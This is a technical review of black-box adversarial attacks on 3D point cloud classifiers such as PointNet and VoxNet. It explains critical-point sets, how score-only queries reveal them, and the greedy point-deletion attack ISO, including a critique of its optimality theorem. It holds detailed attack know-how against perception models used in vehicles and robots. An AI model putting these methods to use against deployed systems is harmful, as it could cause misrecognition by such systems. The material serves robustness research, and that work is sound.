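# Black-box attacks on 3D point cloud classifiers by evolutionary search and greedy point dropping

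## 3D classifiers and what a query reveals about them

A 3D object classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a digital description of a shape and returns the object's name, such as "chair" or "car". The description usually starts as a point cloud, an unordered set of 3D coordinates. Depth cameras and LiDAR scanners (which time the return of laser pulses) produce point clouds directly, and researchers also make them by sampling points from the surface of a computer model. Self-driving cars, drones and robots can use these classifiers to recognise their surroundings, so it matters whether someone could deliberately cause wrong labels. Researchers call an input altered for that purpose an adversarial example, and the procedure that produces it an attack.

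Many attacks on 3D classifiers need the network's internal weights. A black-box attack instead relies on repeated queries, in each of which the attacker sends an input and reads the output. Some black-box attacks look for small displacements of points using evolutionary search, which keeps a pool of candidate changes and breeds better ones from it. Others greedily delete the points that the network relies on. In both cases, how useful a query is depends on how the network turns points into class scores and how much of its output the attacker can see.

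### PointNet

Early 3D classifiers converted a point cloud into a regular grid or a set of images, because the networks of the time expected regular input. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) used the raw coordinates instead. A cloud of n points can be listed in n! orders, all describing the same object, so the network must give the same answer for every order.

PointNet gets there by treating each point separately at first. It applies one small network, with the same weights every time, to each point in turn. This shared network has layers of 64, 64, 64, 128 and 1,024 units, so a point's three coordinates come out as 1,024 numbers, its features. For a cloud of 1,024 points the result is a table with 1,024 rows (points) and 1,024 columns (features). PointNet then keeps the largest value in each column and discards the rest. What remains is one vector of 1,024 features for the whole object,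 and shuffling the rows cannot change it. The final layers, of 512 and 256 units followed by one output per class, turn that vector into scores. In symbols:

f({x₁, …, xₙ}) = γ( MAX( h(x₁), …, h(xₙ) ) )

Here h is the shared per-point network, MAX takes the maximum feature by feature, and γ stands for the final layers.

The choice of the maximum rested as much on experiment as on theory. On the ModelNet40 benchmark, described below, Qi and colleagues measured 87.1% accuracy with the maximum, 83.8% with an average, and 45.0% with a network that read the points in sorted order. Barring ties, each feature comes from a single point, so an attacker who drops a point that supplies no feature leaves the feature vector unchanged. The points whose removal does change the vector form the critical set.

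The full PointNet, however, which reached 89.2%, has two extra alignment networks. One predicts a 3×3 matrix that multiplies all the coordinates, and the other predicts a 64×64 matrix that multiplies the features at an intermediate stage. The coordinate-alignment network is itself a small PointNet with its own maximum over the points, so moving one point can in principle change the matrix applied to all the others. It is therefore strictly true only of the version without alignment that points never interact before the maximum.

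### VoxNet and DGCNN

A volumetric classifier takes a 3D grid of filled and empty cells, called voxels, as input instead of points. The standard example, *VoxNet* (Maturana and Scherer, 2015), maps each point to a cell in a 32×32×32 grid. It scales objects from depth-camera scans to fill 24×24×24 cells. For LiDAR scans it uses a fixed cell size, such as 10 cm, so that a car still appears bigger than a pedestrian.

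They tried three ways of filling the cells:

- The hit grid marks a cell as filled if any point falls in it.
- The binary grid follows each sensor beam, raising the estimated odds that a cell is occupied when the beam stops there and lowering them when it passes through.
- The density grid uses the same counts of stops and passes to estimate how likely the cell is to block a beam.

The choice hardly mattered: on one set of depth-camera scans, accuracy was 70%, 69% and 71% respectively.

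The grid then goes through two 3D convolution layers, which slide small learned filters across the volume and record how strongly each filter responds at each position. The first layer has 32 filters of 5×5×5 cells and moves them two cells at a time, producing 32 response grids of 14×14×14. The second has 32 filters of 3×3×3 cells and moves them one cell at a time, producing 32 grids of 12×12×12. A pooling step keeps the largest value in every 2×2×2 block, which reduces each grid to 6×6×6. The remaining 6,912 values feed into 128 units and then into one output per class, and a softmax function converts those outputs into probabilities that sum to one. About 96% of VoxNet's 921,736 parameters are in the connections between the pooled grids and the 128 units.

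VoxNet has no built-in tolerance for large rotations, so Maturana and Scherer ran it on 12 or 18 rotated copies of each object and pooled the outputs. If the owner of a deployed VoxNet does the same, each query runs the network 12 or 18 times, and the attacker sees only the pooled result.

The two designs waste an attacker's queries in different ways. PointNet ignores changes to points that win no maximum. VoxNet with a hit grid ignores any change that leaves the same cells filled: deleting one of three points in a cell does nothing, and neither does sliding a point about inside its cell. On the other hand, VoxNet's maximum covers only eight neighbouring positions at a time, so far more of the object leaves a trace in the vector that reaches the final layers. This probably explains much of the difference in how the two cope with missing data. When Qi and colleagues removed half of the points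 at random, VoxNet's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 46.0%, while PointNet lost 3.7 percentage points. (Random loss is a much milder test than deletion by an adversary.)

*Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduced DGCNN, which computes each point's features from the point and its 20 nearest neighbours. It finds the neighbours again at every layer, using the features computed so far. PointNet's per-point network is the special case in which a point's only neighbour is itself. DGCNN reached 92.9% accuracy on ModelNet40.

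These networks are old for the field, but they remain the usual targets. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) found that researchers most often attacked PointNet, DGCNN and PointNet++, a successor to PointNet that applies it to local neighbourhoods. *APC* (2026), a defence paper, still tests the same three because they are widely adopted. VoxNet has had much less attention, and the survey lists only one attack paper that used it.

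### ModelNet and KITTI

Most of the experiments use ModelNet, a collection of computer-aided design (CAD) models. The Princeton ModelNet project gathered the models by typing object names into online search engines, then paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to check that each model belonged to its category. ModelNet40 has 12,311 models in 40 categories, 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. ModelNet10 is a subset of 10 common categories, with 3,991 training and 908 test models that the project cleaned by hand and turned to face the same way. To make a point cloud from a model, researchers usually follow Qi and colleagues in sampling 1,024 points evenly over its surface, then shifting and scaling them to fit a sphere of radius one.

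Clouds made this way are unusually clean. They cover the back of the object as well as the front, and they have no sensor noise unless someone adds it. *ModelNet40-E* (2025), a variant of the benchmark, exists because most other tests add only synthetic noise and don't capture real sensing conditions.

KITTI comes closer to those conditions. It is a set of recordings from a vehicle driven through city streets, including LiDAR scans in which people have drawn labelled 3D boxes around the objects. In *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019) made a classification benchmark from it by cutting out the contents of the boxes and keeping the objects with enough points to be easily recognisable. This gave them 5,000 clouds in three classes: car, truck and other. Before any attack, the PointNet they trained on these clouds was right 73.0% of the time,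 and the VoxNet 71.5%. These accuracies are low for only three classes, which makes the attack results harder to interpret, as shown below.

### Levels of access

*Hard-Label Black-Box Attacks on 3D Point Clouds* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) describes three levels of access to a classifier. For a cloud P, f(P) is the list of scores the classifier computes, one per class, and F(P) is the class with the highest score.

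With *white-box* access, the attacker knows f's architecture and weights, and so can compute gradients, which measure how much each score would change if a given point moved slightly. With *score access*, the attacker sees the scores f(P) but not how f computes them. With *label-only* access, also called hard-label, the attacker sees only the label F(P).

An attacker who sees only the predicted label learns much less from a query than one who sees the scores. Suppose a classifier scores a cloud 0.62 for car, 0.30 for truck and 0.08 for sofa. The attacker deletes one point, and the scores become 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07. An attacker who sees these scores learns that the deletion helped and can build on it. If the classifier returns only the label, the attacker sees "car" both times and learns only that the deletion was not enough to change the prediction. Until the prediction flips, every query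 returns the same label, so a search that depends on gradual improvement has nothing to guide it.

Most of the attacks in this field need more than the label:

- Gradient attacks need white-box access. They include the first extensive study of adversarial point clouds, by Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*.
- Iterative salience occlusion (ISO), the greedy deletion attack of Wicker and Kwiatkowska, needs scores even in its black-box form, because it keeps a deletion only if the confidence in the true class does not rise.
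- Differential evolution (DE), an evolutionary search that adds scaled differences between candidates to make new ones, also needs scores. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2020), in *Nudge Attacks on Point-Cloud DNNs*, used it to move as few as one point, ranking candidates by the classifier's per-class probabilities. Their paper also has a gradient version, which is white-box.
- The shape-invariant attack of Huang and colleagues needs scores as well as a surrogate model, a network that the attacker owns and uses to guess which points matter to the target.
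- Label-only attacks arrived later, with *3DHacker* (2023) and then the method of Liu and colleagues. *NoPain* (2025) objects that attacks of this type need a separate optimisation for every cloud, which makes them slow.

Papers use "black-box" for different kinds of access. Naderi and Bajić apply it to any attacker who has only inputs and outputs, whether the outputs are scores or labels. Zhao and colleagues call their evolutionary attack "grey-box" in the text and "black-box" in a table of results. *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025) also counts transfer attacks as black-box. These build the adversarial cloud against a surrogate and then try it on the target, so they may need only one query. When comparing query counts, it is safer to check what each query returned than to rely on what the attack is called.

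### Goals and measures of change

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier F assigns the altered cloud x′ to any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong class t′, chosen in advance. Xiang and colleagues formulate the targeted attack as finding the x′ that minimises a distance D(x, x′) from the original cloud x, subject to F(x′) = t′.

Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones, often much harder. When Zhao and colleagues used DE to move 10 points against PointNet on ModelNet40, the success rate was 63.36% for untargeted attacks and 37.74% for targeted ones. The choice of target also matters. Some papers pick it at random, and others use the class with the second-highest score. Naderi and Bajić note that this class may be the easiest to reach but is often a near-synonym of the original, such as bicycle for motorcycle.

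The distance D can mean several things. If δᵢ is the displacement of point i, the main options are these:

- Number of points changed (l0): how many of the δᵢ are not zero. An attack's point budget is a cap on this number, extended to cover points added or deleted.
- l2 distance: the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of all the δᵢ.
- Largest displacement (l∞): the length of the longest δᵢ.
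- Hausdorff distance: for each point of the altered cloud, find the nearest original point and square the distance to it; then take the largest result.
- Chamfer distance: the same squared distances, averaged instead of maximised.

The last two follow the definitions of Xiang and colleagues, who needed them because l2 pairs each point with its own earlier position, and an added point has none. The table applies all five measures to made-up changes to a cloud of 1,024 points, assuming that each moved point is still closer to its own original position than to any other original point.

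| Change | Points changed | l2 | Largest displacement | Hausdorff | Chamfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one point by 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.00009 |
| Move every point by 0.01 | 1,024 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Delete 100 points | 100 | undefined | undefined | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows have almost the same l2 distance but differ greatly in the number of points and the largest displacement. A small point budget is therefore a poor guide to how visible the change is. The gradient attack of Zhao and colleagues had an average l2 distance of 1.68 when it edited a single point. If the clouds fit a sphere of radius one, that point moved further than the radius on average.

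The zeros in the bottom row are an artefact of measuring distance only from the altered cloud to the original. Every point that survives a deletion sits exactly on an original point, so this distance is zero. Xiang and colleagues did not let the attacker remove points, so they did not have this problem. The Chamfer distance in the survey by Naderi and Bajić also measures from the original cloud to the altered one, so it is above zero when points are deleted. By default it sums the squared distances, whereas Xiang and colleagues average them. For 1,024 points that alone can make a thousandfold difference, so Chamfer figures from different papers are not comparable until one has checked the formula. For deletion attacks, the number of points removed is more useful.

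### Success rate and accuracy under attack

Papers report the outcome of an attack in one of two ways. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs whose prediction the attack changes as intended. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test inputs that the classifier still gets right afterwards. The two add up to 100% only if the classifier made no mistakes before the attack.

Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test clouds right before an untargeted attack runs on all 100. The attack changes 60 of the 90 correct predictions. Of the 10 wrong predictions, it leaves 6 unchanged, moves 3 to a different wrong class and accidentally corrects 1. Accuracy under attack is 31%, from the 30 clouds that stayed correct and the 1 that became correct. If every changed prediction counts as a success, the success rate is 64%. The two rates add up to 95% rather than 100% because the 6 unchanged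 errors count in neither and the corrected cloud counts in both. A researcher who attacked only the 90 correctly classified clouds would report a success rate of 60 out of 90, or 67%, for the same attack.

Zhao and colleagues' results show the same gap between error rate and success rate. Their one-point gradient attack on PointNet left accuracy at 68.01%, an error rate of about 32%, but they report a success rate of 25.00%. PointNet misclassified roughly 11% of ModelNet40 before the attack, so clouds that were wrong both before and after it could easily account for the remaining 7 percentage points.

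Subtracting accuracy under attack from 100% overstates an attack's success rate, and the error grows as the classifier's original accuracy falls. *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* (2025), a paper on defences, reports accuracy under attack but not success rate. Its undefended baseline classified 70.99% of ModelNet40 correctly, and 53.04% after a white-box attack that deletes 200 points. That drop of about 18 points is 25% of the clouds that were classified correctly at the start, assuming the attack corrected none of the others, whereas subtracting from 100% would give a success rate of 47%. Wicker and Kwiatkowska also report accuracy under attack, so any comparison with a success rate from another paper has to account for their KITTI PointNet's starting accuracy of 73.0%.

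## Critical points and how queries find them

Deleting a point can change PointNet's scores only if it changes the vector of maxima that reaches the final layers. Most points in a large cloud don't change this vector when deleted, so an attacker who knew which ones do, the critical points, could ignore the rest. Wicker and Kwiatkowska showed that an attacker who can see the scores can find the critical points with about one query for each point in the cloud.

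### The critical set

Take a cloud of four points and a network that computes only three features for each:

a = (5, 1, 0), b = (2, 4, 1), c = (1, 3, 6), d = (4, 2, 3)

The maximum is (5, 4, 6). Point a supplies the 5, b the 4 and c the 6, while d supplies nothing. The table shows the effect of deleting each point in turn.

| Points left | Feature vector | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | (5, 4, 6) | |
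| b, c, d | (4, 4, 6) | Feature 1 falls; d now supplies it |
| a, c, d | (5, 3, 6) | Feature 2 falls; c now supplies it |
| a, b, d | (5, 4, 3) | Feature 3 falls; d now supplies it |
| a, b, c | (5, 4, 6) | None |

The critical set is therefore {a, b, c}. Writing L(x) for the feature vector of a cloud x, Wicker and Kwiatkowska define it as

C(x) = { xᵢ ∈ x : L(x \ {xᵢ}) ≠ L(x) }

where x \ {xᵢ} is the cloud without point xᵢ. Whether a point belongs depends on which other points are present. Once a has gone, the vector is (4, 4, 6), and deleting d as well lowers it to (2, 4, 6). So d, which was irrelevant in the full cloud, is now critical.

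Qi and colleagues, who introduced the idea, built the set in a slightly different way. For each of the K features they pick a point that attains the maximum, and the critical set C_S of a cloud S is the collection of those points. It has at most K members, because one point can supply several features but no feature needs more than one point. They also proved that

f(T) = f(S) whenever C_S ⊆ T ⊆ N_S

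The upper-bound shape N_S contains every position in space whose features do not exceed the maxima of S in any dimension. An attacker can therefore add some points, as well as delete some, without changing the feature vector. In the example, adding a fifth point with features (3, 4, 5) would leave the vector at (5, 4, 6).

The two definitions agree unless points tie. If the cloud held a second copy of a, deleting either copy would leave the 5 in place, so neither would be critical by the deletion definition. The construction of Qi and colleagues would still pick one of them. *Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks* (Levi and Gilboa, 2024) uses the stricter definition, in which a critical point must exceed every other point in at least one feature. Under this definition, the critical set is no longer guaranteed to preserve the output, because when a is duplicated the set is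 only {b, c}, which gives (2, 4, 6).

### How large the set is

PointNet has 1,024 features, so the bound of K members is only informative for clouds of more than 1,024 points. Levi and Gilboa proved that if a PointNet computes F features for each of N points, and N is larger than F, at least N − F points have no influence on the prediction when moved very slightly. In a cloud of 2,048 points, that is at least half of them.

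Measured critical sets are well below the bound. Wicker and Kwiatkowska found that about 450 to 500 of 2,048 points, or 22% to 24%, were critical in 1,000 ModelNet test objects. In *Learning to Sample*, Dovrat, Lang and Avidan (2018) used clouds of 1,024 points and a PointNet without the alignment networks, and found an average of 429 critical points, or 42%, over the ModelNet40 test set. The comparison is rough because the teams trained their own networks, but doubling the number of points seems to add few critical ones, as expected when the number of features stays the same. With 429 critical points and 1,024 features, each critical point supplies about 2.4 features on average.

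Dovrat and colleagues also ranked the points of each cloud by the number of features each supplied and kept only the top of the ranking. With the top 512 points, accuracy was 87.3%, the same as on full clouds, which is what the theory predicts if those 512 usually include the whole critical set. With 256 points it was still 86.3%. With 64 it fell to 45.6%, below the 49.4% the same network reached on 64 points spread evenly over the object. The number of features a point supplies is therefore a poor measure of how much it matters to the label.

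Training can make the set of critical points much smaller. Meyer and Reitmann (2026), in *Synthetic LiDAR Data Generation and Deterministic Downsampling for Point Cloud Classification*, put a small PointNet-like filter in front of a PointNet and trained the two together, so that the classifier received only the filter's critical points. They did this to save computation on a Raspberry Pi. The filter reduced 1,024 points to between 40 and 60 distinct ones. With its output set to 64 points (some of them duplicates), the combined network classified 88.36% of test objects correctly, compared with 91.09% for an ordinary PointNet given all 1,024 points. Meyer and Reitmann did not attack their system, but an attacker would have far fewer points to consider.

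### Robustness or weakness

Qi and colleagues attributed PointNet's robustness to missing data to its small critical set. In addition to deleting half of the points at random, they tested keeping an evenly spread half, which lowered accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points. The probability that a single random deletion hits a critical point is the size of the critical set divided by the number of points. This is about 23% for Wicker and Kwiatkowska's point clouds, so more than three quarters of random deletions have no effect.

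Wicker and Kwiatkowska reversed this argument, reasoning that a small critical set leaves an adversary with few points to target. In their example of a car, which PointNet at first recognised with 94% confidence, random deletion had to remove 1,905 points before the label changed, while their ISO attack had to remove 26. *Beyond Defenses* (2026), a paper on making point cloud classifiers more robust, still attributes models' heavy dependence on a few critical points to max pooling.

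I would expect, on this reading, that deleting the entire critical set would be devastating. It isn't.

Dovrat and colleagues deleted the whole critical set from every test cloud at once, and PointNet's accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 87.7%. They concluded that "the critical set is not that critical". Levi and Gilboa found something similar. They deleted between 10% and 90% of the points and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where a lower figure means more damage. For PointNet, the area was 64.08 when critical points were deleted first and 68.65 when points were deleted at random.

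The likely explanation is that when a critical point is deleted, a neighbour usually takes its place with a slightly lower value, as d did for a. The per-point network h is continuous, so points close together on a surface have similar features. Deleting the critical set once leaves all of these substitutes in place. An attacker who recomputes the set after each deletion can remove the substitutes too, though this takes more deletions. Wicker and Kwiatkowska give the same reason why PointNet's accuracy does not fall to zero as soon as their attack has removed a quarter of the points.

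The choice of critical points also makes a large difference. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, tried several ways of choosing points from the critical set. The best method cut PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 to 58.1% by deleting 200 of 1,024 points, while deleting 200 at random left it at 87.7%. This method did far more damage than Dovrat and colleagues did by removing about twice as many points. A list of critical points is only a starting point for an attack because it does not rank them, which was Zheng and colleagues' main criticism of the theory.

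### Finding the set by deletion

With white-box access, finding the critical set takes one run of the network: the attacker notes which point supplies each feature. A black-box attacker can't see the feature vector. Theorem 1 of Wicker and Kwiatkowska states that queries are enough anyway, provided that the target is a PointNet and all the weights in its final layers are non-zero. The proof is also the procedure:

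1. Send the whole cloud and record the scores.
2. Delete one point, send the rest and compare the new scores with the recorded ones.
3. Put the point back and repeat step 2 for the next point.

Deleting a critical point changes the feature vector, and the non-zero weights are supposed to carry that change through to the scores. Deleting any other point leaves both the vector and the scores unchanged. The critical set is then every point whose deletion changed the scores.

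A full pass over a cloud of n points takes n + 1 queries, one reference query and one for each point deleted. That is 1,025 queries for a cloud of 1,024 points and 2,049 for one of 2,048. The five rows of the table above are the five queries for a four-point cloud. No query depends on the result of another, so the attacker can send them all at once. If the attacker then permanently deletes a point, finding the new critical set takes n − 1 queries, because the first pass already supplied the scores of the reduced cloud.

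Wicker and Kwiatkowska timed their attack on KITTI both with access to the network and as a black-box attack without it. Against PointNet, the attack took an average of 5.06 seconds per object with access and 24.28 seconds without, and accuracy under attack was the same in both cases.

An attacker can save queries by deleting points in groups if critical points are rare enough. If deleting a whole group leaves the vector unchanged, none of its members is critical, since deleting fewer points can't lower a maximum further than deleting more. One query therefore rules out the whole group. If the scores change, the attacker tests the members one at a time. Assuming critical points fall into groups at random, when 23% of points are critical, groups of three are best and save about 12% of the queries. At 42%, grouping takes more queries than testing every point singly. For a set as small as the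 one that Meyer and Reitmann's filter selects, about 5% of the cloud, groups of five would save more than half.

If a classifier accepts only a fixed number of points, an attacker can effectively delete a point by overwriting it with a copy of another. Qi and colleagues padded small inputs the same way, and noted that it doesn't matter which point is copied, because a duplicate can't raise a maximum.

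### Where the theorem's premises fail

**Inactive units.** Non-zero weights don't guarantee a visible change, because PointNet's final layers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero whenever their weighted input is negative. Suppose the example network passes its three features to a single ReLU with weights of 1, 1 and 1 and a constant of −20. The full cloud gives 5 + 4 + 6 − 20 = −5, and the cloud without point a gives −6. The unit outputs zero both times, so the scores are identical even though a is critical. In a real PointNet, the first of the final layers has 512 units, and a change in one feature reaches every active unit. It is very unlikely that all of them would be inactive or that their responses would cancel exactly. Nor does every weight have to be non-zero, since a change can still affect the output if it can reach it by another route.

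If a ReLU before the maximum makes a feature zero for every point in the cloud, all the points tie and that feature makes none of them critical. The deletion test correctly shows no change.

Deleting one of two identical points never changes the output, so a pass over a cloud with duplicates can miss important positions. Wicker and Kwiatkowska avoid this problem by treating a cloud as a set, which has no duplicates by definition. Real inputs may well contain them, especially after padding, but the attacker has the coordinates and can easily remove exact copies before sending any queries. Two different points that tie for a maximum are harder to spot, but exact ties between non-zero features should be rare.

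A point that supplies no feature to the main maximum may still supply one to the full PointNet's coordinate-alignment network, in which case deleting it changes the features of all the other points. Such a point is critical by the deletion definition, so the test still gives the right answer, but a critical point need not supply any of the 1,024 final features.

The bound on the size of the set also fails, because Qi and colleagues gave each of the two alignment networks its own maximum over 1,024 features. Adding these to the main maximum raises the limit to 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 points, more than most test clouds contain. This matters little to an attacker, because a deletion that acts through the alignment matrix changes the scores just as well.

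In DGCNN, deleting a point also changes the neighbourhoods of the points around it, so a deletion pass may find a change for almost every point and rule out very few. Zheng and colleagues restrict the critical-set theory to networks in which a single point determines each pooled feature. *InfoCons* (2025) tested an extension of the theory, Levi and Gilboa's earlier Critical Points++ ranking, on eight point cloud models. On PointNet++, the ranking put important points at the bottom, so deleting the points it rated least critical made accuracy fall rapidly.

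Volumetric classifiers need a different definition of the critical set. Wicker and Kwiatkowska found that every filled cell has some salience in VoxNet, so all of them would count as critical. They kept only the most salient 25%, a threshold chosen to match PointNet. The size of VoxNet's critical set therefore reflects their choice of threshold and is not evidence about the network.

The test assumes that the same cloud always gets the same scores. If a service picks 1,024 points at random from each input, the scores can change between queries, and every deletion may appear to matter. Sending the reference cloud twice takes one extra query and will usually reveal the problem.

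A service may round its scores to two decimal places. If deleting a point moves the score for "car" from 0.6213 to 0.6209, the attacker reads 0.62 both times and wrongly concludes that the point is not critical. The problem is worse for very confident predictions because softmax flattens out near one, where 0.99996 and 0.99991 both round to 1.00. Rounding is less likely to hide the points an attacker most wants, since deleting them changes the score most. In Wicker and Kwiatkowska's car example, the winning class after 26 deletions was "sofa", at 32.3%. Confidence in "car" must therefore have fallen from 94% to at most 32.3%, an average of at least about 2.4 percentage points per deletion. Changes of that size are visible at two decimal places, although many of the individual changes may have been smaller.

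When an attacker sees only the label, deleting one point at a time reveals almost nothing about which points are critical. The same car needed 26 well-chosen deletions before its label changed, so the classifier would probably return "car" for all 2,049 queries in such a pass. Dovrat and colleagues point out that PointNet uses 1,024 numbers to represent one of only 40 classes, which means that many different feature vectors lead to the same label. They also found that most clouds kept the correct label even without their entire critical set. A single deletion is informative only when the cloud is already close to the boundary between two classes, and a label-only attacker must first use queries to move it there.

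## Iterative salience occlusion: deleting points greedily

An attacker who knows the critical set still has to decide which of its points to delete, and in what order. Wicker and Kwiatkowska designed iterative salience occlusion (ISO) to make those decisions. The goal is the smallest deletion that changes the label. If F(x) is the label of the full cloud x and |x| is the number of points in it, the attacker wants to

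minimise |x| − |x′| over all x′ ⊆ x, subject to F(x′) ≠ F(x)

A cloud of 2,048 points has about 10⁶¹⁶ subsets, too many to check, so ISO searches greedily. It deletes one point at a time, keeps a deletion only if the classifier's confidence in the true class doesn't rise, and then puts back the points it didn't need to delete.

### The algorithm

Let p(x′) be the confidence in the true class when the attacker sends the cloud x′. ISO starts with x′ = x and works as follows:

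1. Find the critical set of x′ and rank its points by salience, some measure of how much each point matters.
2. Take the points in that order. Delete point xᵢ if p(x′ \ {xᵢ}) ≤ p(x′), and otherwise leave it in. Stop as soon as the label is wrong.
3. Take the deleted points one at a time, and put each one back if the label is still wrong with it in place.
4. If the ranking ran out before the label changed, return to step 1 with the reduced cloud. If the label did change but the attacker wants to go on searching, return to step 1 with the full cloud and a different ranking.

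The four-point cloud used earlier to explain the critical set can also illustrate the steps. Its points have the features a = (5, 1, 0), b = (2, 4, 1), c = (1, 3, 6) and d = (4, 2, 3), and its critical set is {a, b, c}. Suppose the final layers combine the three maxima, f₁, f₂ and f₃, into a score s = 3f₁ + 2f₂ + f₃. Confidence in "car" rises with s, and the label is "car" when s is at least 24.

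| Action | Points left | Maxima | s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the full cloud | a, b, c, d | (5, 4, 6) | 29 | "Car" |
| Delete a | b, c, d | (4, 4, 6) | 26 | Still "car"; keep the deletion |
| Delete b | c, d | (4, 3, 6) | 24 | Still "car"; keep the deletion |
| Delete c | d | (4, 2, 3) | 19 | Label changes; stop deleting |
| Put a back | a, d | (5, 2, 3) | 22 | Still wrong; a stays in |
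| Try b | a, b, d | (5, 4, 3) | 26 | "Car" again; b stays out |
| Try c | a, c, d | (5, 3, 6) | 27 | "Car" again; c stays out |

ISO ends up deleting b and c. Two deletions are the minimum here because no single deletion changes the label. Without the restoration step, the attacker would have deleted three points.

Wicker and Kwiatkowska require only that the ranking depend on salience and never repeat an order until it has used all the others. In their survey, Naderi and Bajić describe ISO as picking critical points at random. A black-box attacker can naturally rank points by how far the confidence falls when each one is deleted, with the largest falls first, because the deletion pass that finds PointNet's critical set already measures this.

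The acceptance rule also keeps deletions that leave the confidence unchanged. With full-precision scores this should rarely matter, since ISO considers only critical points. If a service rounds its scores, ties become common, and ISO will delete many points that contribute little. The restoration step can put those points back using only the label. But a black-box attacker needs a query for each point in step 2 and each attempted restoration in step 3, so these unnecessary deletions add to the total number of queries.

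One pass of restoration can also miss points that could be put back. Suppose ISO tries to put back point a, the label reverts to "car", and a stays out. It then puts back point b successfully. If b lowers the confidence in "car", putting back a might no longer make the label revert, but ISO doesn't try it again. Repeating step 3 until no more points can be put back would fix this, but it would take more queries.

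### Stopping and targeted attacks

ISO takes a stopping function g as one of its inputs. It is a yes-or-no test that encodes what the attacker wants, and Wicker and Kwiatkowska give three examples:

- Confidence reduction: p(x) − p(x′) > k, for a chosen amount k.
- Any misclassification: F(x′) ≠ F(x).
- A targeted misclassification: F(x′) = t′, for a chosen wrong class t′.

A time limit also works as a stopping condition. They call ISO an "anytime" algorithm because the attacker can stop it under any condition, and note that a slight change would make it return the best result found so far.

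The printed pseudocode has a mistake in its main loop, which runs *while* g is true but should presumably run *until* g is true. All three goals are false before the attacker deletes any points, so the loop as printed would end immediately and return the original cloud. The text also describes g as a termination condition, and the step that resets the cloud makes sense only if g is one.

Read this way, the targeted version is rather crude. Step 2 still uses only the confidence in the true class, so nothing steers the search towards t′. It stops at any wrong label, and if that label isn't t′, ISO discards the result and starts again from the full cloud with another ranking. Restoration can also undo a success. It checks only that the label is still wrong, so putting a point back may change the prediction from t′ to a third class.

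An attacker who sees all the scores could do better by accepting deletions that raise the confidence in t′, stopping only when the label is t′, and restoring a point only if the label stays t′. Naderi and Bajić list ISO as both targeted and untargeted because of the function g, but Wicker and Kwiatkowska's experiments all measure untargeted misclassification.

### Does ISO find the smallest deletion?

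Wicker and Kwiatkowska distinguish heuristic attacks, which may miss an adversarial example that exists, from verification methods, which can guarantee that none exists. They class ISO as a verification method. In Theorem 2, they argue that ISO will find the smallest adversarial deletion, if one exists, provided its stopping function is true only after it has tried every possible ranking. Their proof is that trying every order of the critical points amounts to exhaustive search, and restoration removes any unneeded deletions from the result of each order.

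The theorem doesn't hold, even with the slight change mentioned above, in which ISO stores the smallest deletion found so far. The theorem needs that change because the printed algorithm keeps only the result of the last ranking.

The acceptance rule is one obstacle. Suppose a classifier gives "car" a confidence of 0.60 and "truck" 0.40. Deleting either point a or point b alone raises the confidence in "car" to 0.65, but deleting both lowers it to 0.40 and changes the label to "truck". When ISO tests each point, it compares 0.65 with 0.60 and leaves the point in. It therefore never tries deleting both, whichever comes first in the ranking. If no other deletion changes the label, ISO will go through every ranking without finding an attack.

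A network with PointNet's structure can behave like this. Take three points with two features each, a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0, 0), and let t be the sum of the two maxima. The full cloud gives t = 2, the cloud without a or without b gives t = 1, and the cloud without both gives t = 0. Two ReLU units in the final layers are enough to compute

z = −0.405 + 1.024·ReLU(t) − 1.238·ReLU(t − 1)

and the confidence 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is then 0.60, 0.65 and 0.40 respectively. The critical set is {a, b}, ISO rejects both points in both orders, and the only deletion that works is {a, b}.

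The theorem would still fail if ISO accepted every deletion, whatever the effect on the confidence. ISO recomputes the critical set only when a ranking runs out, and a small solution may need a point that wasn't critical at the start.

The car example shows this if the threshold drops from 24 to 21. Deleting a and d gives the maxima (2, 4, 6) and a score of 20, which changes the label, and no other pair does. But d is not critical in the full cloud, so it isn't in the ranking, and ISO works through only a, b and c. Deleting any two of them leaves a score of 22 to 24, so in every order ISO deletes all three and reaches 19. Putting any one of them back returns the score to between 22 and 24, so restoration fails for each point and ISO ends with three deletions when two would be enough. Every deletion in this example lowers the confidence, so the acceptance rule has no effect.

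Recomputing the critical set after every deletion would solve this case, because once a is deleted, d supplies the first feature and joins the set. But a black-box attacker would have to make a new pass over the cloud each time.

The theorem would hold if ISO accepted every deletion and ranked all the points instead of only the critical ones. Some ranking would put the smallest adversarial set first, and ISO would delete exactly that set before the label changed. But trying every ranking is an inefficient form of brute force, because 450 critical points alone have about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ orderings, far more than the 10⁶¹⁶ subsets of the whole 2,048-point cloud.

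None of this affected the experiments, which never came near an exhaustive search. Wicker and Kwiatkowska stopped ISO after 2 seconds per object on ModelNet10 and 5 seconds on ModelNet40. *A Deeper Look at 3D Shape Classifiers* (2018), a comparison of networks for points, voxels and images, measured 3.1 milliseconds per cloud for PointNet on a single graphics card. At that speed, PointNet could classify about 1,600 clouds in 5 seconds.

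In practice, ISO is a heuristic attack. Each set of deletions it finds changes the label, so the number of points deleted is an upper limit on the minimum needed. If it finds none before the cutoff, that is no evidence that the object is safe. A better or longer search could therefore lower the accuracies below but not raise them.

### Salience in VoxNet

To design one attack for both kinds of network, Wicker and Kwiatkowska described PointNet and volumetric classifiers as having the same three stages: feature computation, max pooling, and fully connected final layers. In a volumetric network, the analogue of a critical point is a filled cell whose response after the convolutions is the largest in its pooling block.

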